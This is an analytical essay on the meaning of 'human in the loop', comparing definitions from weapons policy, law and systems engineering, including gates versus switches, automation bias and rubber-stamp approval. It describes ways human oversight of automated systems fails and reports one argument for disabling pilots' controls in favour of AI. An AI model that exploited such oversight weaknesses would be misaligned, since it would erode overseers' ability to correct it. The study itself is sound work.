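On the second reading, the process could finish by itself but ought not to. *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of how companies use software that automates model building, reports the argument that human intervention is essential when automation's impact is both significant and potentially harmful. "Essential" can't mean that the machine would stop without a human, because a machine that stopped would do no harm. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, similarly present the human as an ethical safeguard, and say that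 many new rules require a human for high-risk uses.

By their account, this attitude is fairly recent. The designers of early expert systems such as MYCIN and DENDRAL tried to minimise human intervention, which they regarded as inefficient or inconsistent. Opinion shifted after some prominent failures, including the discovery that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, produced racially biased results. A program that its designers thought needed no human intervention could later be judged to need it, even if its code had not changed.

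*Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, falls between the two readings. It describes the human as supplying input that the system "cannot reliably generate on its own". That wording leaves open how reliable a system must be. If a program handles 10,000 insurance claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 200 wrong decisions daily. An insurer might tolerate 200 small overpayments but not 200 refusals of urgent treatment. The program's abilities are the same in both cases, so whether it needs a person depends on a judgement about what ought to happen.

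The readings give different results for a lender whose program refuses applicants with no human review. The process finishes every time, so on the first reading it is not human-in-the-loop. Many people would say that it ought not to run this way, so on the second reading it does need human intervention. Meng's definition, taken literally, would then apply to a system with no human in it, because a process can need intervention without getting it. Presumably nobody wants this result, so anyone who adopts the second reading has to add that the person is actually there.

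An active-learning program for a film recommendation service gives the opposite result. It fits the definition on the first reading because it stops when people stop supplying labels, but few would think it wrong for such a program to learn without human help.

Under the second reading, the definition also depends on a dispute about values and evidence. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* argues that we don't want a person in the loop if the person makes the system less accurate. The column cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in which AI alone was substantially better at detecting fake hotel reviews than AI with a human, and a 2025 Stanford study in which adding doctors to an AI diagnostic system did not improve its accuracy. It also suggests, while admitting that this is more controversial, that if AI could land an aircraft by weighing a hundred variables that no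 human could integrate, the safest course might be to turn off the pilots' controls.

These findings are evidence against relying on a human to correct errors in those tasks. They matter less if the human is there to be accountable. A hospital might want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis even if the doctor doesn't make it more accurate. So two people could agree on every fact about a diagnostic system and still disagree about whether it needs human intervention, because they want the human for different reasons.

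Neither reading specifies who intervenes, when, or with what power. Wagner and colleagues ask what options the person has, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability they bear. Two banks, for example, might both require a person to confirm each loan refusal. At the first, a clerk sees a score and a button, and handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. At the second, an officer reads the file, can telephone the applicant and may approve the loan against the score. Both processes stop without a person, and a regulator might insist on a person at both, so both qualify on either reading. Excluding the clerk's click as too trivial to be an intervention would require a definition of "intervention" as well.

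### Is the definition too wide?

Barshi's coffee maker runs while its owner sleeps, but somebody has to fill it with water, so the whole process of making coffee is human-in-the-loop by Meng's definition. If we also count design, development and governance as human intervention, it is hard to name a machine that is not human-in-the-loop.

Wilson and colleagues object similarly to a definition they consider typical, which requires human input in algorithmic decision-making "at some level". They call it "sufficiently vague as to be practically meaningless". Meng's definition is somewhat tighter, because a process can have human input that it doesn't need. It can also exclude some processes, if we specify where they begin and end. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft at 10,000 feet unaided, so the definition does not apply to that process. Meng's human-in-the-loop process is roughly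 the opposite of automation as Billings defined it.

Most of the trouble comes from deciding where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux point out that the result of applying their own, much narrower definition also depends on how one marks off the decision process. But a wide definition makes this choice easier to abuse, because it counts human involvement in more places. If an applicant asks a lender whether there is a human in the loop, the lender could say yes because people labelled its training data two years ago, even though the applicant wanted to know whether anyone would read the application.

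One defence of the wide definition is that people use other equally broad words without trouble. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and forty-tonne lorries, and a road authority can use the word without confusion as long as it states a bridge's weight limit in tonnes. Researchers could likewise use "human in the loop" for a family of arrangements they want to study together, and then describe the particular arrangement at hand. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) take roughly this approach to law. They keep the general term but set out the "panoply of roles" that humans might play, so that regulators can choose among them rather than "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

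Another advantage of Meng's broad definition is that it applies whether the human or the AI is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because the human controls the system and the AI assists. Such a system still meets Meng's definition, since it needs the human even more.

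This defence depends on the second step, the description, which writers often omit. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that inconsistent use of the phrase leaves people unsure what kind of oversight is intended. Wilson and colleagues say that a careful account should cover who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. For the spam filter, the description could be as short as this: "Contractors label the emails that the model finds hardest before each retraining. Their labels change the next version but cannot release an email that the filter has already blocked." If a lender described its own labellers in the same way, the applicant would know that nobody was going to read the application.

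## The narrow definition that no output occurs without a human act

On the narrow definition, a person is in the loop only if the system produces no output until that person acts. The people who label a lender's training data are therefore not in the loop, because the finished program can refuse applicants without them. Supervisors who can intervene but don't have to act before the system does are "on the loop", so they don't count either. The debate about autonomous weapons made this distinction between "in" and "on" the loop familiar.

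### Weapons that wait for a command

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, divided robotic weapons into three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

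The campaigners quote an earlier US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, so they did not invent these terms. But their version spread, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), credits them for its typology.

Human Rights Watch also blurred its own categories by counting some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, raised this concern. According to the writer Peter Singer, its operator had only a veto and half a second to use it, and few operators would overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system"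 included weapons under human supervision. The department's term therefore covered even weapons with an attentive supervisor, which Human Rights Watch did not consider fully autonomous.

"In the loop" was also vague. It could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even just programming a weapon for a mission, as ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey replaced the three categories with five levels adapted from research on supervisory control. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other specialists.

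| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
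| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involved | Unacceptable |

The first three levels all meet the 2012 definition of "in the loop", since none allows an attack without a command. Sharkey rejects the third because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

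Sharkey also objects to the fourth level because an attack that goes ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. So for him it matters whether the operator approves or vetoes, but requiring approval is not enough to make an attack acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted his scale but reworded level 4 as supervision by a human who can override the program and abort the attack, without mentioning a time limit.

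Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, say that a human-in-the-loop system takes no action until a human approves it. The actions must come slowly enough for the human to evaluate each one, so the arrangement suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Hobbs and Li recommend putting the human on the loop when people may be too slow or when not every decision needs approval. Leaving the human out of the loop may be appropriate when the machine can't stay in regular contact with an operator.

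### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux set out to generalise and sharpen the definitions from the weapons debate. They define both roles by what would happen without the human. Each definition concerns a person H and a decision process P, the bounded sequence that leads from an input to an output. In slightly simpler words than theirs:

- **In the loop (Definition 1):** H is in the loop of P if and only if no run of P can effectively generate an output without H's contribution.
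- **On the loop (Definition 2):** H is on the loop of P if and only if every default run of P generates an output, but in some possible run H intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides the output or P itself.

A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Both definitions also contain the phrase "and if, then because", which means that the person counts as in or on the loop because of this causal position. The output may be a prediction, score or recommendation as well as a final decision.

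Baum and Laux call the first kind of human act a gate and the second a switch. The word "effectively" in Definition 1 covers sign-offs. Even if a program has already worked out its answer, a signature is a gate, however routine, if the answer has no effect until somebody signs. If nobody has to sign, a person who watches an output go through makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still think watching serves a purpose, because the person would have stopped a bad output.

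On the ten-level automation scale, the change from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto comes between levels 5 and 6. On Sharkey's scale, it comes between levels 3 and 4. The change is one more step up in machine authority on the ten-level scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in the kind of role the human has.

This makes the definition easy to test without judging how closely the approver was paying attention. If nobody attends the approval queue for a day and outputs still take effect, the system does not meet the definition.

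The test requires facts about the system that outsiders may not have. Singer described the C-RAM operator's power as a veto, which makes the operator a switch. But a US Army publication that Human Rights Watch quotes says that the operator certifies the target, which sounds like a gate. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator who describes pressing a button to authorise the weapon, and adds that the system can also operate without human input. The gun may have several modes, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

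The same reasoning works when the human and the machine swap roles. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters, monitors the aircraft's path and, if the pilot is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the machine is the switch, because the pilot flies and the machine intervenes only in an emergency. Hobbs and Li report that Auto GCAS has been credited with saving 13 pilots.

A person who is only a switch can still be necessary for a particular output. Suppose a shop's program sets 1,000 prices every morning and publishes them at noon, and a manager changes three of them before then. Without the manager, the program would still have published 1,000 prices, but not the three changed ones. Baum and Laux say that the manager is on the loop at the level of the process, but in the loop at the level of the outcome for those three prices. If every price needed the manager's approval,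 the manager would be in the loop of the process, and so of all 1,000 outcomes.

Anyone who saw only the three changed prices couldn't tell which arrangement the shop used. They would have to know what happens to a price the manager ignores.

Some common arrangements don't fit either definition neatly. If a lender's program approves easy applications and refers hard ones to an officer, the officer is not in the loop for the whole process, because some approvals occur without the officer. But the officer isn't simply on the loop either, because the referred applications wait for the officer to act. Applying the definitions to each part of the process separately solves this, since the officer is in the loop for the referred applications.

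A similar difficulty arises if ten clerks share a queue and any of them can approve a case. No particular clerk is necessary, so Definition 1, read literally, puts none of them in the loop. The definition works better if H stands for the job rather than the person doing it.

### Intervening before, during and after

A switch only helps if someone can use it in time. Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of on-the-loop control by when the human acts, and the shop's manager could use all three.

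Changing a price before noon is synchronous control. Control is synchronous if the human can act before the output takes effect, even if not within seconds. A manager who reviews a batch of prices overnight, before the shop publishes any of them, still exercises synchronous control, though with a delay.

Suppose the manager reads the sales figures on Friday, sees that umbrellas were too cheap all week, and adjusts the program. This is asynchronous control. It changes next week's prices but doesn't affect the umbrellas already sold.

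The third form, anticipatory control, means setting limits before the system runs, such as a rule that no price may fall below cost. The manager then judges the range of prices the program may choose from rather than each price. Baum and Laux think this form may still work for AI agents that act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to review each action.

Only synchronous control can put a human in the loop for a particular outcome. The other two forms of control change the process instead, which is why Definition 2 includes interventions in "P itself".

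Every design choice limits what a system will do later, but Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from design by three conditions. The human must act while the system is in service, have a specific use in mind, and be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. A price floor that nobody can change once the program is running, for example, is part of the program's design.

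These extra forms make "on the loop" much broader than "in the loop". The definitions concern systems in use, so they leave out the years of development that Rahwan counts as a slow loop. But programmers who study crash reports from cars in use and then send the cars an update seem to qualify as asynchronous supervisors.

### One driver in several loops

Baum and Laux illustrate the definitions with an autonomous vehicle whose driver has several roles during one journey.

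| Decision process | What happens if the driver does nothing | The driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The destination stays as it was | In the loop |
| Changing lanes | The car stays in its lane | In the loop |
| Choosing a route around traffic | The car picks a route | On the loop, synchronous |
| Emergency braking | The car brakes | On the loop, anticipatory, if the driver can adjust the settings |

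The last row depends on speed. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in a second, so a driver who takes a second to notice that the car is braking for a plastic bag is too late to prevent the braking. The driver is therefore not a synchronous supervisor of it. But a driver who can set how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a legal range, has some control over future braking.

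Under the narrow definition, whether the driver of this car is in the loop depends on which of the car's actions is being considered. It doesn't depend on whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who falls asleep is still in the loop for lane changes, because the car can't change lanes without the driver's confirmation. Under the two tests that Merat and colleagues proposed, physical control and monitoring, the same driver would be out of the loop.

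### A legal definition based on involvement

Lawyers have also used a definition that covers both gates and switches. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". Their examples include a doctor who chooses whether to use an AI diagnostic tool, a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search while it is running, and a commander who decides against attacking a recommended target.

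Crootof and her co-authors describe a company whose program scans CVs and video interviews and rejects candidates with no human review, which leaves humans "off" the loop. If a manager gains the power to change individual rejections, the company has a human in the loop by their definition but on the loop by Baum and Laux's, because the rejections go out whether or not the manager looks at them. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, complains that Crootof and her co-authors' legal definition conflates the two. They say in a footnote that it includes people whom others would call on the loop.

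The human does not have to be effective either. Crootof and Margot Kaminski had each taken a stricter view in earlier work. Crootof, for example, had argued that weapons with only nominal human involvement should count as effectively autonomous. In their joint article, they dropped the requirement of effectiveness to examine laws that involve people in decisions without ensuring that those people can do the job.

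Crootof and colleagues chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they call it "misleading" because it focuses on a single decision and leaves out everybody else who affects the result, such as those who design the system or evaluate it afterwards. The hiring company had nobody "in" the loop, but people still decided what the program would look for in a CV. They also think this narrow view leads to poor regulation.

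Their other reason is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where the boundaries of the task are drawn, even if the system stays the same. If a lift's task is to move to the requested floor, it has no human in the loop, since buildings no longer employ lift operators. But if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop.

### Rubber stamps and boundaries

The advocacy group Article 36 described a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop under Baum and Laux's Definition 1, because the weapon won't fire without the press. DiNapoli argues that a concept with no threshold for the quality of human involvement is useless as a standard, and misleading if people take it to imply more. Both objections apply to Baum and Laux's definition, which sets no such threshold.

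Baum and Laux accept that the button-presser is in the loop, but deny that this amounts to oversight. Their first two definitions describe only the person's causal position. Definition 3 adds the standard for oversight, which requires a human who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks. The button-presser doesn't meet this standard. A supervisor whose approval isn't required may meet it, and they argue that some legal requirements for oversight are really requirements for a capable supervisor of this kind.

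Human Rights Watch had instead built the quality of supervision into the label, counting a poorly supervised weapon as effectively out of the loop. That makes the label more informative but harder to apply. People can disagree about whether half a second, or five seconds, is enough to supervise a gun, but they can usually find out whether it fires without permission. Under Baum and Laux's clearer test, however, somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on would satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

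A harder objection to answer is that the definition depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The British training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, which researchers made with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft by radar and launches the missile, which then flies to a set region, finds the target with its own radar and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the process includes the launch, but out of the loop if it covers only the guidance to the target.

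People may agree on the facts of such cases and still disagree about whether a human is in the loop. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly with a fighter whose pilot "calls plays" for them. DiNapoli writes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker, a judge who has written about AI and national security, holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine.

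Baum and Laux can reject Baker's argument because their definitions exclude work done before a system enters service. They answer the general problem by saying that a person is only ever in the loop of some stated process. The pilot can then be described, without contradiction, as in the loop of the launch and out of the loop of the guidance. But Baum and Laux give no rule for choosing the process, so a manufacturer could truthfully mention only the one that sounds more reassuring. Stating the process makes the omission easier to notice, because the reader can ask who, if anyone, could stop the missile after launch.

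### Why a gate may be a poor check

Baum and Laux think a person who must approve every output is often badly placed to catch mistakes, because needing that person's approval makes them part of the process. They have to keep the work moving as well as question it. A clerk who must approve 400 cases a day holds up the queue by pausing over one of them. The clerk may also have approved similar cases all week, so admitting that today's case is wrong could mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong too.

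They don't claim that the two roles are incompatible, and the driver in their example both sets the destination and supervises the driving. They also accept that people who take part stay engaged and familiar with the work, while a supervisor who only watches may not. Research on operators who leave the control loop supports this. So their argument is more persuasive about a clerk approving a machine's finished answers than about a pilot flying by hand, who has to think about the aircraft to fly it.

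When the person who approves each output is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, so that one person handles individual decisions while others look for patterns or check that the organisation follows its rules. Suppose the clerk wrongly approves 2% of the 400 daily cases, and an independent reviewer rechecks 20 of the 400 at random. Eight bad approvals go out each day, and the reviewer's sample includes one every two and a half days on average. The reviewer could discover the clerk's problem within a few weeks, but most of the bad approvals would already have taken effect.

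They also suggest designing the system to show the clerk when the clerk's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. This could interrupt a habit of agreeing with the machine, but only if the benchmark doesn't make the same mistakes.

Moving someone outside the process doesn't guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning program in an intensive care unit. The program sends alerts by itself and the clinician can override them, so the clinician is a switch. After long use, however, the clinician has learned to see danger in the patterns the program looks for, even when overriding an alert. If the program misses a kind of deterioration, the clinician may miss it too. A hospital that wanted an independent check would need somebody who can still assess the patients without the program.

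## Proposals to replace the phrase with a description of the design

On the narrow definition, a clerk who must approve every loan refusal and an officer who picks one of three repayment plans offered by a program are both in the loop, because nothing happens until they act. But the clerk can only say yes or no, and the officer decides what the customer will pay. Some authors have concluded that no single definition is adequate, and that people should instead describe how the human and the machine divide the work.

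### Singh and Szajnfarber's architectures

In *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complained of a "preposition salad" and offered a taxonomy of what they call architectures. An architecture is how tasks are divided between humans and AI and how the two relate. One function can have several architectures. For example, engineers can keep a car in its lane by making it sound a warning when it drifts or by making it steer back by itself.

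In an early version of the project, Singh and Szajnfarber reviewed missile defence, driver assistance, email, facial recognition at borders and other applications until new cases stopped adding anything. They later reported in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* that they had expanded two high-level concepts, presumably "in" and "on" the loop, into eleven architectures. The decision tree in their slides *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) has thirteen end points. The two in which the AI asks a person for help may be later additions, since the other eleven would match the earlier count.

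The first question in the tree is whose action is "strictly necessary", the human's, the AI's or both. If only one of them has to act, the next question is whether the other steps in on its own initiative or waits for a request. The question after that is whether the other's access is direct or indirect. Direct access means taking control or doing part of the task, while indirect access means giving information or warnings, or changing settings.

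Singh and Szajnfarber use the answers to choose the preposition. A party that steps in uninvited is "on" the loop if its access is direct and "over" it if indirect. A party that waits for a request is "along" the loop if its access is direct and "under" it if indirect. They reserve "in the loop" for arrangements that need both. Some of the driving functions in this table come from their slides, and the rest are invented.

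| Who has to act | Architecture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | AI on the loop | The car brakes by itself to avoid a collision |
| Human | AI over the loop | The car beeps when it drifts out of its lane |
| Human | AI along the loop | The driver presses a button and the car parks itself |
| Human | AI under the loop | The driver asks how far the remaining charge will go |
| Both | Human-AI team | The driver steers and the car controls the speed, and neither can do the other's part |
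| Both | Human approver | The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it |
| Both | Human selector | The car offers three routes and waits for the driver to pick one |
| AI | Command by veto (human on the loop) | The car announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels |
| AI | Human supervisor (human on the loop) | The car drives while the driver watches and can take the wheel |
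| AI | Executive command (human over the loop) | The driver switches the car to a more cautious mode |
| AI | Human feedback loop (human over the loop) | The driver rates the trip and the car adjusts the next one |
| AI | Human along the loop | The car hands the wheel to the driver at roadworks |
| AI | Human under the loop | The car asks a remote worker whether a road is closed |

Singh and Szajnfarber argue that earlier frameworks concentrated on AI that advises people and on people who supervise AI, and neglected newer arrangements. Their own taxonomy treats people and AI almost symmetrically, so it includes machines that supervise people.

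### Choosing an architecture in four steps

Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, sets out a procedure for using the taxonomy. The example below applies it to a hypothetical lender.

1. Select a level of analysis. The lender could look at single applications or at the yearly revision of its lending rules. It chooses single applications.
2. Allocate the tasks and relationships at that level. A program scores each application and an officer must approve every refusal, which makes the officer a human approver.
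3. Assess what could go wrong with this architecture. Singh matches known difficulties, such as time pressure and too much trust in the AI, to the architectures where they matter most. An officer who agrees with the program all week may stop reading the files.
4. Assess the system in the conditions where it will run. If the officer will receive 400 refusals a day, time pressure is close to certain. The lender could hire more officers, or let the program refuse the clear cases and refer only the doubtful ones, which would put the officer along the loop.

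A rule that requires a person at every refusal would exclude that last option. The procedure at least makes the lender notice that it is choosing between having a person review every case briefly and having one review a few cases properly.

### Does the architecture change the result?

Thirteen names are worth learning only if the differences between them matter in practice. Writing in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the systems engineering society INCOSE, Singh and Szajnfarber described a simulation of an uncrewed vehicle crossing a minefield. A human, an AI or some combination of the two judged whether each road was clear. They combined seven ways of judging the roads with three ways of choosing a detour, which gave 21 architectures.

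Singh and Szajnfarber assumed that the human would be slow but fairly consistent, judging 65% to 85% of roads correctly depending on the terrain. They assumed that the AI would be faster but less consistent, at 55% to 85%. They also made the human slightly less accurate after every decision, to represent fatigue.

Two of the architectures, the human approver and the human-AI team, are defined as "in the loop". The approver checked the AI's confidence in its judgement of each road and redid the judgement if that confidence was too low. In the team, the human judged grassy and rocky roads and the AI judged the rest. On larger maps, the approver's vehicle hit noticeably more mines, while the team's results did not get much worse. Both architectures would have met a rule that required only a human in the loop.

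The approver did badly partly because Singh and Szajnfarber programmed the simulated human to tire, so the results can't establish how much fatigue would impair a real operator's judgement. They do show that the same fatigue per decision can do more harm in one architecture than in another. The ranking also depended on the terrain. When every road was of one type, the team could no longer divide the work and lost its advantage.

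The simulation also assumed that a human was always free to help. Waymo's driverless cars rely on remote staff, and there are fewer staff than cars. This usually works because few cars need help at once. Singh and Szajnfarber note that the arrangement is less suited to a day like the one when power cuts in San Francisco stalled many of the cars.

### The human as an oracle

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the human's part using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and can't work out. They start from the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a person.

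Chiodo and colleagues sort systems by how many of the machine's questions are "real". A question counts as real only if different answers leave different outputs possible. The power to stop the machine doesn't make a question real, because a stopped machine has no output. They illustrate the classes with a route planner in a car.

In *trivial monitoring*, the person has no real questions to answer. If x is the input and M is the machine's calculation, the output is M(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine. A planner that shows the driver one route to accept or reject belongs here. Because the person's contribution is easy to identify afterwards, a court may put too much of the blame on them. Chiodo and colleagues' example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the operator only 0.2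 seconds before it. The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone. By their account, the operator bore both criminal and civil liability, despite Uber's flawed software and poor safety culture.

In an *endpoint action* the person answers one real question at the end, and the answer is the output. If h is the person's response, the output is h(M(x)). The planner now shows several routes and the driver picks one. Responsibility is still fairly easy to trace because the driver made an identifiable choice, but the driver may not know how the planner arrived at those routes or what it left out.

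In an *involved interaction*, the machine alternates between calculating and asking the person questions, with no preset limit on the number of questions. It uses each answer in its next calculation. The driver and the planner work out together when to leave, what kinds of road to use and where to stop. Each question shows the person part of what the machine is doing, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake. If the trip goes wrong, however, it is harder to tell which answer or calculation caused the problem.

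Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system's output and assigning responsibility for it. They argue for this in words rather than deriving it from the mathematics. An investigator with a full record could rerun the machine with one of the person's answers changed. This would settle some cases but not all, because the person might then have answered the later questions differently too.

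They still favour involved interaction, and suggest dividing the blame as British courts did in asbestos cases. Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused a worker's cancer. The courts set each employer's liability in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Something similar might work for a company and an operator who jointly produced a bad decision, though hours of exposure are easier to measure than influence on a computer's output.

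The three classes also leave gaps. Suppose the driver chooses only whether to avoid motorways, and the planner then works out the route. The driver has made one real choice, but that choice isn't the output, so this is neither an endpoint action nor an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately left out such intermediate types. They point out that twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 routes, although no driver could use the list. They also admit that it is hard to establish which class a real system belongs to, since a machine could collect many answers and not use them.

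### AI in the loop

Natarajan and colleagues think the phrase is often used for systems that should be called AI-in-the-loop. A service that recommends videos is human-in-the-loop if people correct unsuitable choices, but the AI weighs their corrections and decides what to show. In another case, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and an AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may change the prescription, or reply that the patient is in acute pain and relieving it matters more. They call this AI-in-the-loop because she makes the decision and could treat the patient without the AI.

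The expression is older than their paper. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) announced a conference on the theme, arguing that practitioners who say "human in the loop" usually mean a model that essentially doesn't need people.

Natarajan and colleagues see testing as the main practical difference. It makes sense to judge the video service by the accuracy of its recommendations. An accurate warning about steroids may still not help the patient if the physician ignores or misreads it, so a hospital should compare patients' health with and without the AI. The risks also differ, because the video service has to guard against people who feed it bad corrections, while the physician needs to see the reason for the AI's warning.

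Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer can change with the size of the task. They would treat detecting drug interactions as human-in-the-loop, but general diagnosis, which may include it, as AI-in-the-loop. The test also depends on who has authority, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without thinking would presumably still count as in control.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues say that deployed decision systems contain no loop, and they want to drop the metaphor for those systems altogether. They also object to putting the AI in the loop instead, because this still assumes a loop and reduces a relationship with many dimensions to movement along one. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed something similar, "computers in the loop", to keep people at the centre.

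Their larger complaint is that the phrase reassures people without informing them. They call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", meaning language that presents a system as favorably as possible and leaves out its drawbacks. Claims that a human in the loop guarantees oversight are so common online, they write, that AI-generated search summaries repeat them. Companies may also have had a legal motive to mention a human without giving details, because a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. The reassurance may also be unwarranted. They cite a meta-analysis in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

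These proposals suggest questions to ask when the phrase appears. Does the human take part while the system is learning, or while it makes decisions? If during decisions, what effect is the human supposed to have, and is there any evidence of it? A lender that couldn't name one refusal its reviewers had reversed would struggle to provide that evidence.

The argument is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues don't measure how customers or regulators understand the phrase. They propose surveys and observation of the people who are supposed to be in the loop, including how often those people override the AI. The word "loop" is also probably not the main reason the phrase misleads people. A lender could mislead applicants just as well by advertising "human review", or by correctly saying that it has a "human approver" without mentioning that the approver has 72 seconds for each case.

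*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) still keeps the loop, as a model in which the person and the machine run the same cycle of sensing, deciding and acting on a shared task. It warns against reducing the human in the loop to "a static checkpoint". The model probably suits a person and a program revising a text together better than it suits an officer approving a loan.

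### One route or several

The taxonomies disagree even about a simple route planner.

| What the planner does | Singh and Szajnfarber | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one route and starts unless the driver rejects it | Command by veto, on the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Shows one route and waits for the driver to accept it | Human approver, in the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Shows several routes and waits for the driver to choose | Human selector, in the loop | Endpoint action |

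Singh and Szajnfarber make their main distinction between the top two rows, because the planner in the second row can't start without the driver. Baum and Laux separate a switch from a gate at the same point. Chiodo and colleagues treat those two rows as the same, since in both the driver can only let the route through or stop it. They draw the line between the bottom two rows, where the driver first gains some influence over which route the car takes. Singh and Szajnfarber distinguish those rows too, but only as two kinds of human in the loop.

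Which line matters more depends on the risk. If a hospital's program might send out a dangerous dose while the staff are busy, the hospital should care whether the dose waits for approval. If the program's doses might be slightly wrong for many patients, approval isn't enough, because a doctor who can only refuse a dose can't correct it.

Natarajan and colleagues make another distinction, between human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems. They classify route planning as human-in-the-loop because the AI does nearly all the work, but treatment planning as AI-in-the-loop when a physician selects and adapts one of the AI's plans. Yet a driver who picks one of the planner's routes seems to do much the same thing as the physician.

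### The cost of being precise

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to remember, even if people disagree about what they mean. Few people would guess that "over the loop" means changing the settings, or that "under the loop" means answering the machine's questions. The short vocabulary is still in use. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sorts systems into only two groups: those where the human takes part in most or all control decisions, and those where the human takes over when something fails. A human who approves a few important decisions and leaves the rest to the AI doesn't clearly fit either group.

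Legislators who wanted a precise taxonomy would have to choose between competing ones. A law based on Chiodo and colleagues' classes could treat a person who must approve each decision as only a monitor, while one based on Singh and Szajnfarber's would count the same person as in the loop. Companies would also have a reason to design systems that barely qualified for whichever label the law favoured. But vague rules also have drawbacks. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that requirements for human oversight risk codifying vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control.

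Instead of using the labels, a regulator could perhaps ask a company what happens if nobody acts, whether the person can change the output or only stop it, and whether the person chooses when to step in or waits for a prompt from the system. The company could answer in a few sentences without learning any of the thirteen labels, but someone would still have to check the answers.

The answers may also change while the system is running. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, notes that human involvement can shift during an operation, which makes rigid classifications less useful. When a Patriot battery switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode during an attack, the operator goes from approving launches to being able to veto them. An accurate description of the battery would have to cover both modes and who is allowed to switch between them.

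## How the definitions classify the same systems

The table below applies three definitions to Patriot and four other cases, with separate rows for Patriot's two modes and for a coding agent with and without approval prompts.

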